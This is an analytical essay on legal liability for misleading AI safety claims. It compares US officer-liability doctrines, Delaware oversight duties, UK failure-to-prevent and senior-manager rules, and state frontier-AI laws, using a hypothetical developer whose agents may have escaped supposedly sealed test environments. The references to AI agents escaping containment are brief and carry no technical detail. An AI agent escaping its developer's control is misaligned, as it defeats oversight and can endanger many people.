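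The phrase "ignored or missed" lets California argue for more than one state of mind. Missing a sign is carelessness, while ignoring one suggests that somebody noticed it and did nothing, which could be recklessness. In a newsletter six days after suing, Bonta made only the harsher claim, that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). To decide which happened, a court would need to know whether an alert reached a person, what that person concluded, and whether a competent person, without hindsight, would have recognized the alert as a sign of an escape.

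None of the allegations described so far clearly amounts to willful blindness. Failing to build the promised monitoring would count only if someone at OpenAI believed agents were probably escaping and chose not to look. If OpenAI skipped it because engineers were busy, that was at most reckless. A muted alert or a canceled inspection would be better evidence of willful blindness. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, including by answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. That may be unlawful, but it would keep facts from the state rather than from OpenAI's own officers.

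The easiest accusation to prove is probably that OpenAI lacked evidence when it called its environments secure. A court would ask what tests the company had run on them by then, and whether those tests were good enough for models skilled at hacking. As under the FTC's substantiation rule, the court could answer both questions from dated records without deciding whom to believe.

A judge in California may never need to make most of these findings. If the assurances were likely to deceive the public, the state can get its injunction whether OpenAI lied or was careless. The parties could also settle without any admission, as companies usually do with the FTC. Whether OpenAI lied would then remain unresolved, even though the evidence to resolve it may well exist. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything it had on the July intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI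 to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026)).

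## When do officers and directors answer for what they did not know?

If California wins its case against OpenAI, the company will pay the penalties. Individual officers usually pay only if someone proves more about what they knew than is needed against the company, as the FTC must to make an executive refund customers. But under a few American statutes, an officer can be guilty of a crime he didn't know the company was committing, because he had the power to prevent it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

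### Mice in the warehouse

The doctrine grew out of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Under the act, shipping contaminated food or a misleadingly labeled drug is a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over three bad shipments but couldn't agree on a verdict for the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter admitted that the law could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong. He thought Congress had preferred to put that hardship on those with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" than on a helpless public. He declined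 to define which employees were responsible enough to be guilty, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

The doctrine's other leading case concerns John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings along the walls and a chewed bale of lime Jell-O. After the FDA wrote again, Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who said that the Baltimore vice president was already dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found the warehouse cleaner but not free of rodents.

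Park testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and he paid $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3 in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger held that prosecutors need to show only that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The first FDA letter mattered because Park learned from it that he couldn't rely on his system of delegation.

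An officer can argue in his defense that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, since the act doesn't require the impossible. He has to produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The size of the company may not be enough to show he was powerless. Burger remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 stores, he might still be able to prevent elementary violations in 16 warehouses.

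### Prison for the egg farmers

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The hens and barns had been testing positive for salmonella since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. In 2010, by an official estimate, about 56,000 Americans fell ill from contaminated eggs. Inspectors found rodents, broken traps, and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

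Both men pleaded guilty as responsible officers but said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one. The majority reasoned that the DeCosters were being imprisoned for their own negligence rather than for what their employees had done. The dissenting judge, Clarence Beam, pointed out that the government had found nobody at Quality Egg who knew the eggs were contaminated, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017, according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*.

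It remains unclear whether a prosecutor must prove that the officer was careless. Raymond Gruender, who voted with the majority in *DeCoster*, thought the prosecutor must, and Justice Potter Stewart read *Park* the same way in his dissent. But Burger never used the word "negligence" for his standard, and many lawyers still describe the crime as one of strict liability.

If a similar statute covered the hypothetical AI company's claim about sealed environments, Officers B, C and D could be guilty, because each had the authority to get the six connections checked and didn't. Officer E, who did get them checked, would be innocent if the crime requires negligence. If it doesn't, E would have to argue that nobody in E's position could have found the leak.

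### The executives who failed to stop a fraud

A misdemeanor conviction can have consequences for an executive that are far more serious than the sentence. The drug company Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as less addictive than other pain medicines. Three senior executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, admitting only that they had the authority to prevent or correct the fraud and had failed to. Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and together they gave up about $34.5 million in pay. The Department of Health and Human Services then barred them from federal health programs for 20 years, which made it hard for any company that sells to those programs to employ them. The department later reduced the ban to 15 years and then to 12.

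The executives objected that a crime requiring no intent could not be a misdemeanor "relating to fraud", as the law on exclusion required. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, because the conduct behind their convictions was the company's fraud. It also saw no serious constitutional problem if the government refused to deal with officers who could have stopped a fraud against it and didn't. But the judges sent the case back because the department hadn't justified excluding the executives for 12 years. Fleder (2012) explains in *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* that the department had never excluded anyone for more than ten years under that provision.

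### Does the rule stop people from staying ignorant?

If executives can be convicted only of violations they knew about, they have a reason to avoid reports. The doctrine can change that, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warehouse has a 20% chance of an infestation, an inspection costs 2, and clearing an infestation costs 30. Inspecting and clearing any infestation found costs 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 on average. If ignorance is a defense, an executive who doesn't look pays nothing. Now suppose ignorance is no defense, a conviction costs 100, and prosecutors catch half of all violations. Not looking then costs 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 on average, so inspecting is cheaper.

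The result depends heavily on how often prosecutors bring cases. If they catch one violation in ten, the expected loss from not looking is only 2, and ignorance is again the better choice. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years* counts 18 American prosecutions for food crimes in four decades, so the real incentive to look may be weak, although even a small chance of prison could frighten an executive more than this arithmetic suggests. Steven Johnson's *United States v. Winslow*, a commentary on the prosecution of three executives at Magellan Diagnostics, which makes lead-poisoning tests, reports that officials doubt fining companies is always enough and believe convicting individuals can deter more.

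Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, objected that the doctrine punishes people without fault. He wrote that guilt is personal, and that nobody had shown Dotterweich even knew of the shipments. The Eighth Circuit's answer works for officers like the DeCosters, who neglected a duty of their own, but not for an officer as careful as E. Requiring proof of negligence would meet most of Murphy's objection. It would also keep most of the incentive to look, because an officer who avoids obvious checks is usually negligent.

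Prosecutors have often applied the rule less strictly than they could have. In *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018) found that prosecutors had mostly charged people who allegedly knew of the misconduct or took part in it. The article calls for formal safeguards, since future prosecutors may be less restrained. But an executive who notices this restraint could conclude that it is still safer not to know.

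In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which describes strict liability offenses as "generally disfavored". It directs agencies to consider civil enforcement instead and to focus prosecutions on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. The order is aimed at crimes created by regulations and can't repeal the food and drug act, but it probably makes prosecutions like Park's less likely while it is in force. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025), it revives and expands a policy from Trump's first term that President Biden had revoked.

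### Could the doctrine reach AI executives?

The doctrine applies only where a statute supports it, and so far those statutes mostly protect public health and the environment. It does not cover AI safety statements in general, but it might cover statements about AI software that counts as a medical device. Misleading labeling of a device is misbranding, so an officer with authority over a false safety claim on the label could be guilty without knowing it was false. The hypothetical company's agents would not count as medical devices just because a hospital bought them.

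The frontier AI laws in California and New York penalize developers rather than the officers who approve safety statements. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed that penalty in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month. The perjury penalty would have applied to Officer A. It might also have applied to C, because California treats an unqualified statement of something the signer doesn't know to be true like a known falsehood. D, who honestly believed the claim, would probably have had a defense.

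Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed something closer to *Park* for big business generally. Her Corporate Executive Accountability Act, introduced in 2019, would have made it a crime for executives of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to negligently permit certain violations. Congress did not pass it. If a law like that covered safety statements, it could reach D, and prosecutors would not have to show that D was lying. (British banks already have named senior managers who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas.)

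### What directors have to try to find out

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise a company, but there the law is much more forgiving. They bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set the usual standard in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under the version that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2006, directors are liable if they either:

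- utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or
- set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

In both cases directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most Delaware companies have exempted their directors from paying damages for it.

For years shareholders almost never got past the first stage of such a case. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had shipped products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders used their right under Delaware law to inspect company records before suing, then alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, did not discuss it regularly, and had no process for management to report on it, even though managers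 had received worrying test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because a board must at least try to monitor the main safety risk of its business.

The case of Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former president, also shows why prosecutors like the *Park* doctrine. In 2022 jurors couldn't agree on whether he had conspired to hide the contamination from customers. The next year he pleaded guilty to the food-act misdemeanor, which required no proof of intent, and agreed to pay a $100,000 fine.

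The reasoning in *Marchand* implies that the board of a company that builds AI agents should have some regular way of hearing about escapes. Directors who never set one up, or who asked managers to keep such reports from them, would be at serious risk of liability, so the rule covers some motivated ignorance. Directors who read about the six connections and sincerely accepted D's explanation would probably not be liable, even if the explanation was poor. D could face a similar claim as an officer, since a Delaware judge held in 2023 that officers also have oversight duties, but D's sincerity would be a defense to that claim too.

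### The suit against Alphabet's board

On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen brought a derivative suit against 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers. He alleges that they let Google train its AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors the work was "responsible AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). Rosen says Alphabet bought back about $170 billion of its own shares at inflated prices because investors didn't know the legal risk. No court has tested these claims, and Alphabet had not responded by the end of November.

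The suit concerns copyright and privacy rather than safety testing, but it raises the same question about what directors knew. Rosen sued in a California federal court, which would normally apply Delaware law because Alphabet is incorporated there. He says the defendants knew or should have known what Google was doing. Under *Caremark*, showing that they should have known is not enough. His better argument is that they chose an unlawful strategy. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the complaint describes the strategy as an "ask forgiveness not approval" model and as bad faith. Directors act in bad faith when they knowingly have a company break the law for profit.

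Rosen's theory is that Alphabet's board ignored red flags (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). He cites lawsuits against Google from July 2023 onward as evidence of notice, but a lawsuit proves only that someone has accused the company. When the first suits arrived, it was unclear whether copyright law allowed AI training on other people's work, so directors could sincerely have taken the view that suited Google. It would be harder for them to claim a sincere belief that they could use datasets they knew were pirated.

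Rosen's claim that the board misled shareholders in its annual voting documents may be easier to prove, since several federal courts require only negligence for such claims. But "responsible AI" could easily be puffery. He also has to explain why he didn't first ask the board to sue, because that decision normally belongs to the directors. Usually he must show that at least half of them couldn't have judged the request impartially.

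Claims like these can be valuable even when they are hard to win. Shareholders had earlier accused Alphabet's leaders of failing to oversee its compliance with antitrust law, according to Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*. That case settled for $500 million, which Alphabet can spread over ten years. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) ranks the settlement among the largest ever in a derivative suit. In another pending suit, an Oklahoma pension fund relies on Google's long record of privacy penalties (Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026)). Such a record is better evidence of a red flag than a new lawsuit, because directors whose company has already paid for similar conduct can hardly say they thought the complaints were baseless.

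## How does British law reach companies whose leaders did not know of a fraud?

Under American federal law, a company is usually guilty of any crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English judges chose a much narrower rule, under which a large company could often escape conviction because its leaders didn't know about the crime. Parliament has been adding ways around that rule since 2010.

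### A shortage of washing powder

In 1969 a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the cheaper packs ran out, an assistant put out packs at the normal price. The shop manager failed to notice, and the store charged a customer the full price. Prosecutors charged Tesco under a consumer law that required no guilty mind. Tesco had a defense if it had taken reasonable care and "another person" was at fault, so it blamed the manager.

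In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords acquitted Tesco because the manager of one of its hundreds of shops was "another person" rather than part of the company. Only those who control a company, such as its directors, count as its "directing mind and will". Under this identification rule, prosecutors could convict a company of a crime that requires knowledge only if somebody at the very top was guilty.

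That is easy in a small firm whose owner runs everything. In a large company, bad news may never get above middle management, and SHMA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that prosecutors struggled with the rule where responsibility was dispersed. Executives who avoided bad news therefore protected the company as well as themselves.

The High Court applied the identification rule strictly in *SFO v Barclays* (2018). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, wanted to charge the bank over payments to Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis. The judge held that even if the chief executive and finance director had been dishonest, Barclays hadn't been, because its board had kept the final say over the deals. Courts later acquitted all the executives who stood trial. *Corporate Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, states that the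 rule still applies where no statute provides another way to hold a company liable.

### Guilty unless it tried to prevent the fraud

One such route is the offense of failure to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. It came into force on September 1, 2025. A company or partnership, wherever it was formed, commits the offense if:

- it is large, meaning that in the previous financial year it met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees
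- a person associated with it commits one of the listed fraud offenses
- that person intends to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client they serve on its behalf.

An AI developer with 60 employees would count as large if it had a turnover of £50 million and assets of £200 million. Associated people include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. The listed crimes include false accounting, fraudulent trading and the main offenses under the Fraud Act 2006. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

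The company has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it wasn't reasonable to expect it to have any. What its leaders knew doesn't matter. Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer can also be convicted regardless of what they knew, whereas only the company can be convicted of the British offense.

Someone must still have committed fraud. A person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a false statement, intending to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss. They must know that the statement "is, or might be, untrue or misleading". Of the officers who approved the claim about sealed environments, Officer B suspected that it was false and Officer C knew that the evidence was thin, so both knew that it might be misleading. A jury would also have to find them dishonest under the *Ivey* test.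 Officer D did not commit fraud because he or she had no remaining doubt about the claim.

Suppose the AI company is large enough for the act to apply. A sales manager reads the memo about the six unexplained connections, then tells a London hospital that the test environments are sealed, hoping to win a £2 million contract. The chief executive has never heard of the memo. The sales manager has probably committed fraud. If so, the company would be innocent under the identification rule, but under the act it is guilty unless it can prove its defense.

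The Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA* advises large organizations on suitable procedures. A sensible procedure for this company would require someone outside the sales team to check every safety claim against the test records. If the manager had evaded that check by writing from a private email account, the defense might well succeed. It would probably fail if the company had only shown staff an annual training video.

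If D had written to the hospital instead, there would have been no fraud, and the company would be innocent even if it had no fraud-prevention procedures. A company staffed entirely by people like D therefore cannot commit this offense.

The company would also escape liability if it kept the log from its sales staff and they called the environments sealed in good faith. Reasonable procedures would presumably include showing them the log, but a company commits no offense merely by lacking such procedures. Ministers can add crimes to the list without a new act, but only crimes of dishonesty, crimes similar to those already listed, and money laundering, so they probably couldn't add carelessly exaggerating a product's safety.

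The offense can apply to American AI companies because it covers fraud with a British connection, as Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) warned global firms. A lie told in California to a hospital in London could easily be enough of a connection.

British tax law goes further in one respect, because a business can lose its right to reclaim value-added tax if it knew *or should have known* that its purchases were connected to someone else's tax fraud. Solicitors Journal's *Upper Tribunal upholds HMRC's Kittel finding against Opus Labour Services director* describes a director, Jason Giller, who had dealt with five defaulting traders in a row. A tribunal found that he didn't know about the fraud and, with some reservations, that he hadn't turned a blind eye to it. But it found that he should have known, because he had been seriously negligent in failing to check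 and because of what he had seen in an earlier job. The Upper Tribunal dismissed his and his company's appeal in July 2026, in *Opus Labour Services Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). This test could reach someone like D, but it too depends on another person's fraud.

### When a senior manager's crime is the company's crime

The 2023 act also widened the group of people whose guilt counts as the company's. From December 26, 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that provision on June 29, 2026, and extended the rule to all crimes, according to Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) and HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* (2026).

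A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how to manage them (Peninsula's *Organisations to be liable for a broader range of offences* (2026)). At the AI company, the head of testing would very likely qualify, and a head of communications might. Mondaq explains that prosecutors don't have to show that the organization authorized the crime or even knew about it. They only have to show that the manager was doing the sort of thing that people in that job ordinarily do.

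| | Identification rule | Failure to prevent fraud | Section 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must commit the crime | Someone who is the company's directing mind | Any associated person | A senior manager |
| Crimes covered | Most | Listed frauds | All |
| Size of company | Any | Large | Any |
| Defense of reasonable procedures | No | Yes | No |

Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) points out that section 250 has no procedures defense. This is the most debatable part of the section. A company could check every safety claim carefully and still be guilty because its head of testing faked the records. According to Osborne Clarke, it could be guilty even if it was the victim of the crime. One justification is that a company chooses its senior managers and profits from their decisions. Holding the company guilty seems fair when the manager lied to win it a contract, but much less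 fair when the manager was stealing from it.

Section 250 doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove about the manager's state of mind, so the company is still not guilty of fraud if D is the senior manager. But if the head of testing lied, the chief executive's ignorance no longer protects the company.

Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls the change "extraordinary" on paper and notes that it passed through Parliament quietly and unaltered. The change's effect in practice is unknown. Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, prosecutors had not used even the narrower 2023 version in any publicized case.

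### A name beside every responsibility

After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Its complaint led to the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

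Every senior manager in a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, so regulators know whom to ask when something goes wrong. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulators.

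This duty can apply to sincere people who don't check. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023 without having to show that he had lied or suspected a problem. D, who never asked an engineer about the log, would be in a similar position if the AI company were a bank.

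The regime's harshest penalty, up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail, is much harder to impose. The manager must have been aware that the decision could cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect. D's honest belief would be a defense here. Prosecutors don't appear to have used the offense.

### The chief executive's letter

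The regime's best-known case concerned a misleading statement. In July 2019, American authorities arrested the financier Jeffrey Epstein on sex-trafficking charges. The FCA asked Barclays whether it was comfortable about any association between Epstein and its chief executive, Jes Staley. The bank's top lawyer, Bob Hoyt, sent Staley a draft reply and told him to decide for himself whether the draft was fair and accurate.

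The letter said that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Staley approved it after a call of about five minutes, suggesting only a small change to another sentence. JPMorgan, his former employer, then told the FCA about documents on the relationship, and later produced more than 1,200 emails. In messages quoted in the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. They had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015.

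Staley said he had believed the letter was accurate. He thought the FCA was asking only whether he knew about Epstein's crimes, and he read "close relationship" in that sense. Barclays's chairman and lawyer had written the letter, and Staley had queried the phrase with Hoyt.

In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal reheard the whole case and rejected this account. It held that no reasonable professional could have read the sentence his way. Staley himself called Epstein a "very close professional friend" under cross-examination, and he was the only person involved in preparing the letter who knew the facts first-hand. He also had a clear motive to play down the friendship and no reason to expect the emails to come out. The tribunal concluded that he knew both statements were inaccurate.

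The FCA had accused Staley only of recklessness, so it had to show that he was aware of a risk that the letter would mislead the regulator and that taking the risk was unreasonable. Staley conceded that taking the risk would have been unreasonable if he had been aware of it. The tribunal applied the ordinary civil standard of proof and inferred his awareness partly from how obvious the risk would have been to a reasonable professional.

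Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) questions the tribunal's view that the FCA would probably have investigated if Staley had been honest about the friendship. If the law firm is right, Staley had less to fear from the truth than the tribunal supposed. But he could still have been worried about his reputation, and the emails are strong evidence against him whatever his motive was.

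The FCA banned Staley from senior roles in finance and fined him £1,107,306.92 (FCA's *Final Notice* (2025)). It was the first time the regulator had banned the chief executive of a British bank, according to LexisNexis' *UK Upper Tribunal upholds FCA findings against ex-Barclays CEO Staley* (2025).

Honest belief is still a defense to a charge of recklessness. In a 2023 case about three Julius Baer bankers, the same tribunal held that someone who doesn't appreciate a risk is not reckless, even if another person would have spotted it. The FCA lost the case (A&O Shearman, *UK Upper Tribunal overrules FCA finding that bank employees lacked integrity*).

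But recklessness was necessary for only one of the three rules that Staley broke, the duty to act with integrity. The other two require managers to be open with regulators and to disclose what regulators would reasonably expect to know. The tribunal said that a manager could break either one by failing to take reasonable care in approving a statement. If D had been a senior manager at a bank and had told the FCA that the bank's systems were sealed, the FCA could have punished D for carelessness while accepting that D was sincere.

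### Have these laws changed how companies behave?

The oldest failure-to-prevent offense, in force since 2011, makes a company guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Most of the big cases ended in deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company accepts penalties and prosecutors suspend the charges. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £497 million in 2017, and Airbus €991 million in Britain in 2020. In 2018 a jury rejected the adequate-procedures defense of Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had reported its own bribes.

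These settlements show that prosecutors can make a large company pay without proving what its leaders knew, but they aren't evidence that the leaders changed their behavior. The SFO dropped its investigation of individuals at Rolls-Royce in 2019 without charging anyone.

The economist Stefan Zeume found better evidence of an effect in *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017). When Parliament passed the bribery law, the shares of British companies that operated in corrupt countries fell. Those companies then expanded more slowly there than comparable European firms. Investors evidently expected the law to affect these companies. But companies that left corrupt countries may have given up honest business as well as bribes.

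The evidence on the Senior Managers Regime is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behavior, but they had an obvious reason to give their own regulator a favorable answer.

Prosecutors don't appear to have charged any company with failing to prevent fraud. The offense covers only frauds committed since September 2025, and these investigations often take years. Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) reports that the SFO's prosecution of London Mining collapsed in the first half of the year, but that the agency reached its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years. In October 2026 the government said it would go ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. Such payments could help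 most in cases like the AI company's, where only insiders have seen the log.

### Named managers at AI companies

AI developers are already subject to the failure-to-prevent offense and section 250, like other companies that do business in Britain. The Senior Managers Regime doesn't cover them unless they are also financial firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain how senior managers at financial firms that use AI should answer for harm it causes, but the request didn't cover the companies that build AI.

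Parliament has applied part of this idea to internet platforms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's questions. If the company then commits an offense by giving Ofcom false information, that manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule for frontier AI developers could make one named person answerable for what a company tells a regulator about its tests. Anthropic created a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, but no regulator approves the person who holds it or can ban them from the industry.

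Copying the whole regime would be harder. British regulators can control who runs a bank because banks need a license, but an AI developer doesn't need one to train a model. Regulators also have decades of experience judging whether a bank is managed carefully, whereas experts still disagree about how to test an AI agent, so a manager accused of not taking reasonable steps could fairly ask what those steps were. The crime of causing a bank to fail would also have to depend on something other than the company's failure, since an escaped agent could harm a great many people while its developer stayed in business.

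## Should liability for misleading AI safety claims require knowledge, recklessness or negligence?

British regulators can punish a bank's senior manager who carelessly approves a misleading statement. California, New York and Illinois have made a similar choice for frontier developers, but they penalize the company rather than a named person.

### One clause in three states

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

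The word "and" means that sincerity is not enough. Officer D honestly believed that the test environments were sealed but never asked an engineer about the log, so D's company would probably be liable. Officer E's company would not, because E was both honest and careful. Since the exception protects only honest speakers who took reasonable care, the clause is a negligence rule. It is slightly stricter than negligence because it also denies protection to someone who had good evidence for a false claim but privately disbelieved it.

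Before SB 53, California's legislators had already written a law that protects statements based on good faith alone. Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) includes a provision for social purpose corporations, which pursue a social goal as well as profit. It excuses the forecasts in one of their required reports if they supply them in good faith. An older SEC rule, in LegalFix's *Section 230.175*, is closer to SB 53. It protects certain forecasts unless someone shows that the company lacked either good faith or a reasonable basis. SB 53 doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, though courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies.

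The clause covers only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This could happen if a model escapes its developer's control, so the clause would probably cover a claim about sealed test environments, but probably not a claim that agents keep patients' records private.

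Without the exception, which legislators added late, the ban would have been close to strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the exception among changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents, along with cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits planned for 2030.

New York first chose a knowledge test. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, and only in documents that the act required. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) shows that penalties could reach $10 million. The amended act, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses California's clause, as the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows. The amendments dropped the knowledge test and extended the ban to statements made anywhere,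 but reduced the penalties. Illinois put the same clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The three states' agreement is weak evidence that negligence is the right standard, because the later laws follow California's so closely.

The European Union also chose negligence, but for statements to a regulator. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The article doesn't mention what developers tell the public.

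| Law | Statements covered | Who escapes liability | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, its management, compliance with the company's framework | Honest and reasonable speakers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
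| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information the Commission requests | Developers that were neither dishonest nor careless | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the rule, but the penalty sections (for California, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) don't mention smaller developers.

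In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required, which OpenAI disputed. The accusation was mainly about the duty to follow the framework, which is separate from the duty not to make misleading claims. California's attorney general may have left SB 53 off the first page of his November complaint against OpenAI because section 17200 has no exception for honest and reasonable statements.

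### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Congress can override them, and several proposals would limit or replace them.

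Roll Call (2026) reported in June on a House draft that would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would let them enforce general laws that don't target developers. California's consumer-law suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care.

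Congress had passed none of these by early December, so SB 53 still applies and the other two states' laws are due to take effect in January.

### What would each standard protect?

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks the company's new monitoring method makes a catastrophe very unlikely, and most outside experts disagree. Under a negligence rule, a judge might have to decide whether her minority view was reasonable, in a field with no settled tests. A knowledge rule would protect her as long as she believed what she said. It would also protect a colleague who warned of a danger that everyone else dismissed. Unpopular views about a new technology are sometimes right, and companies may stop publishing them if courts can punish sincere mistakes.

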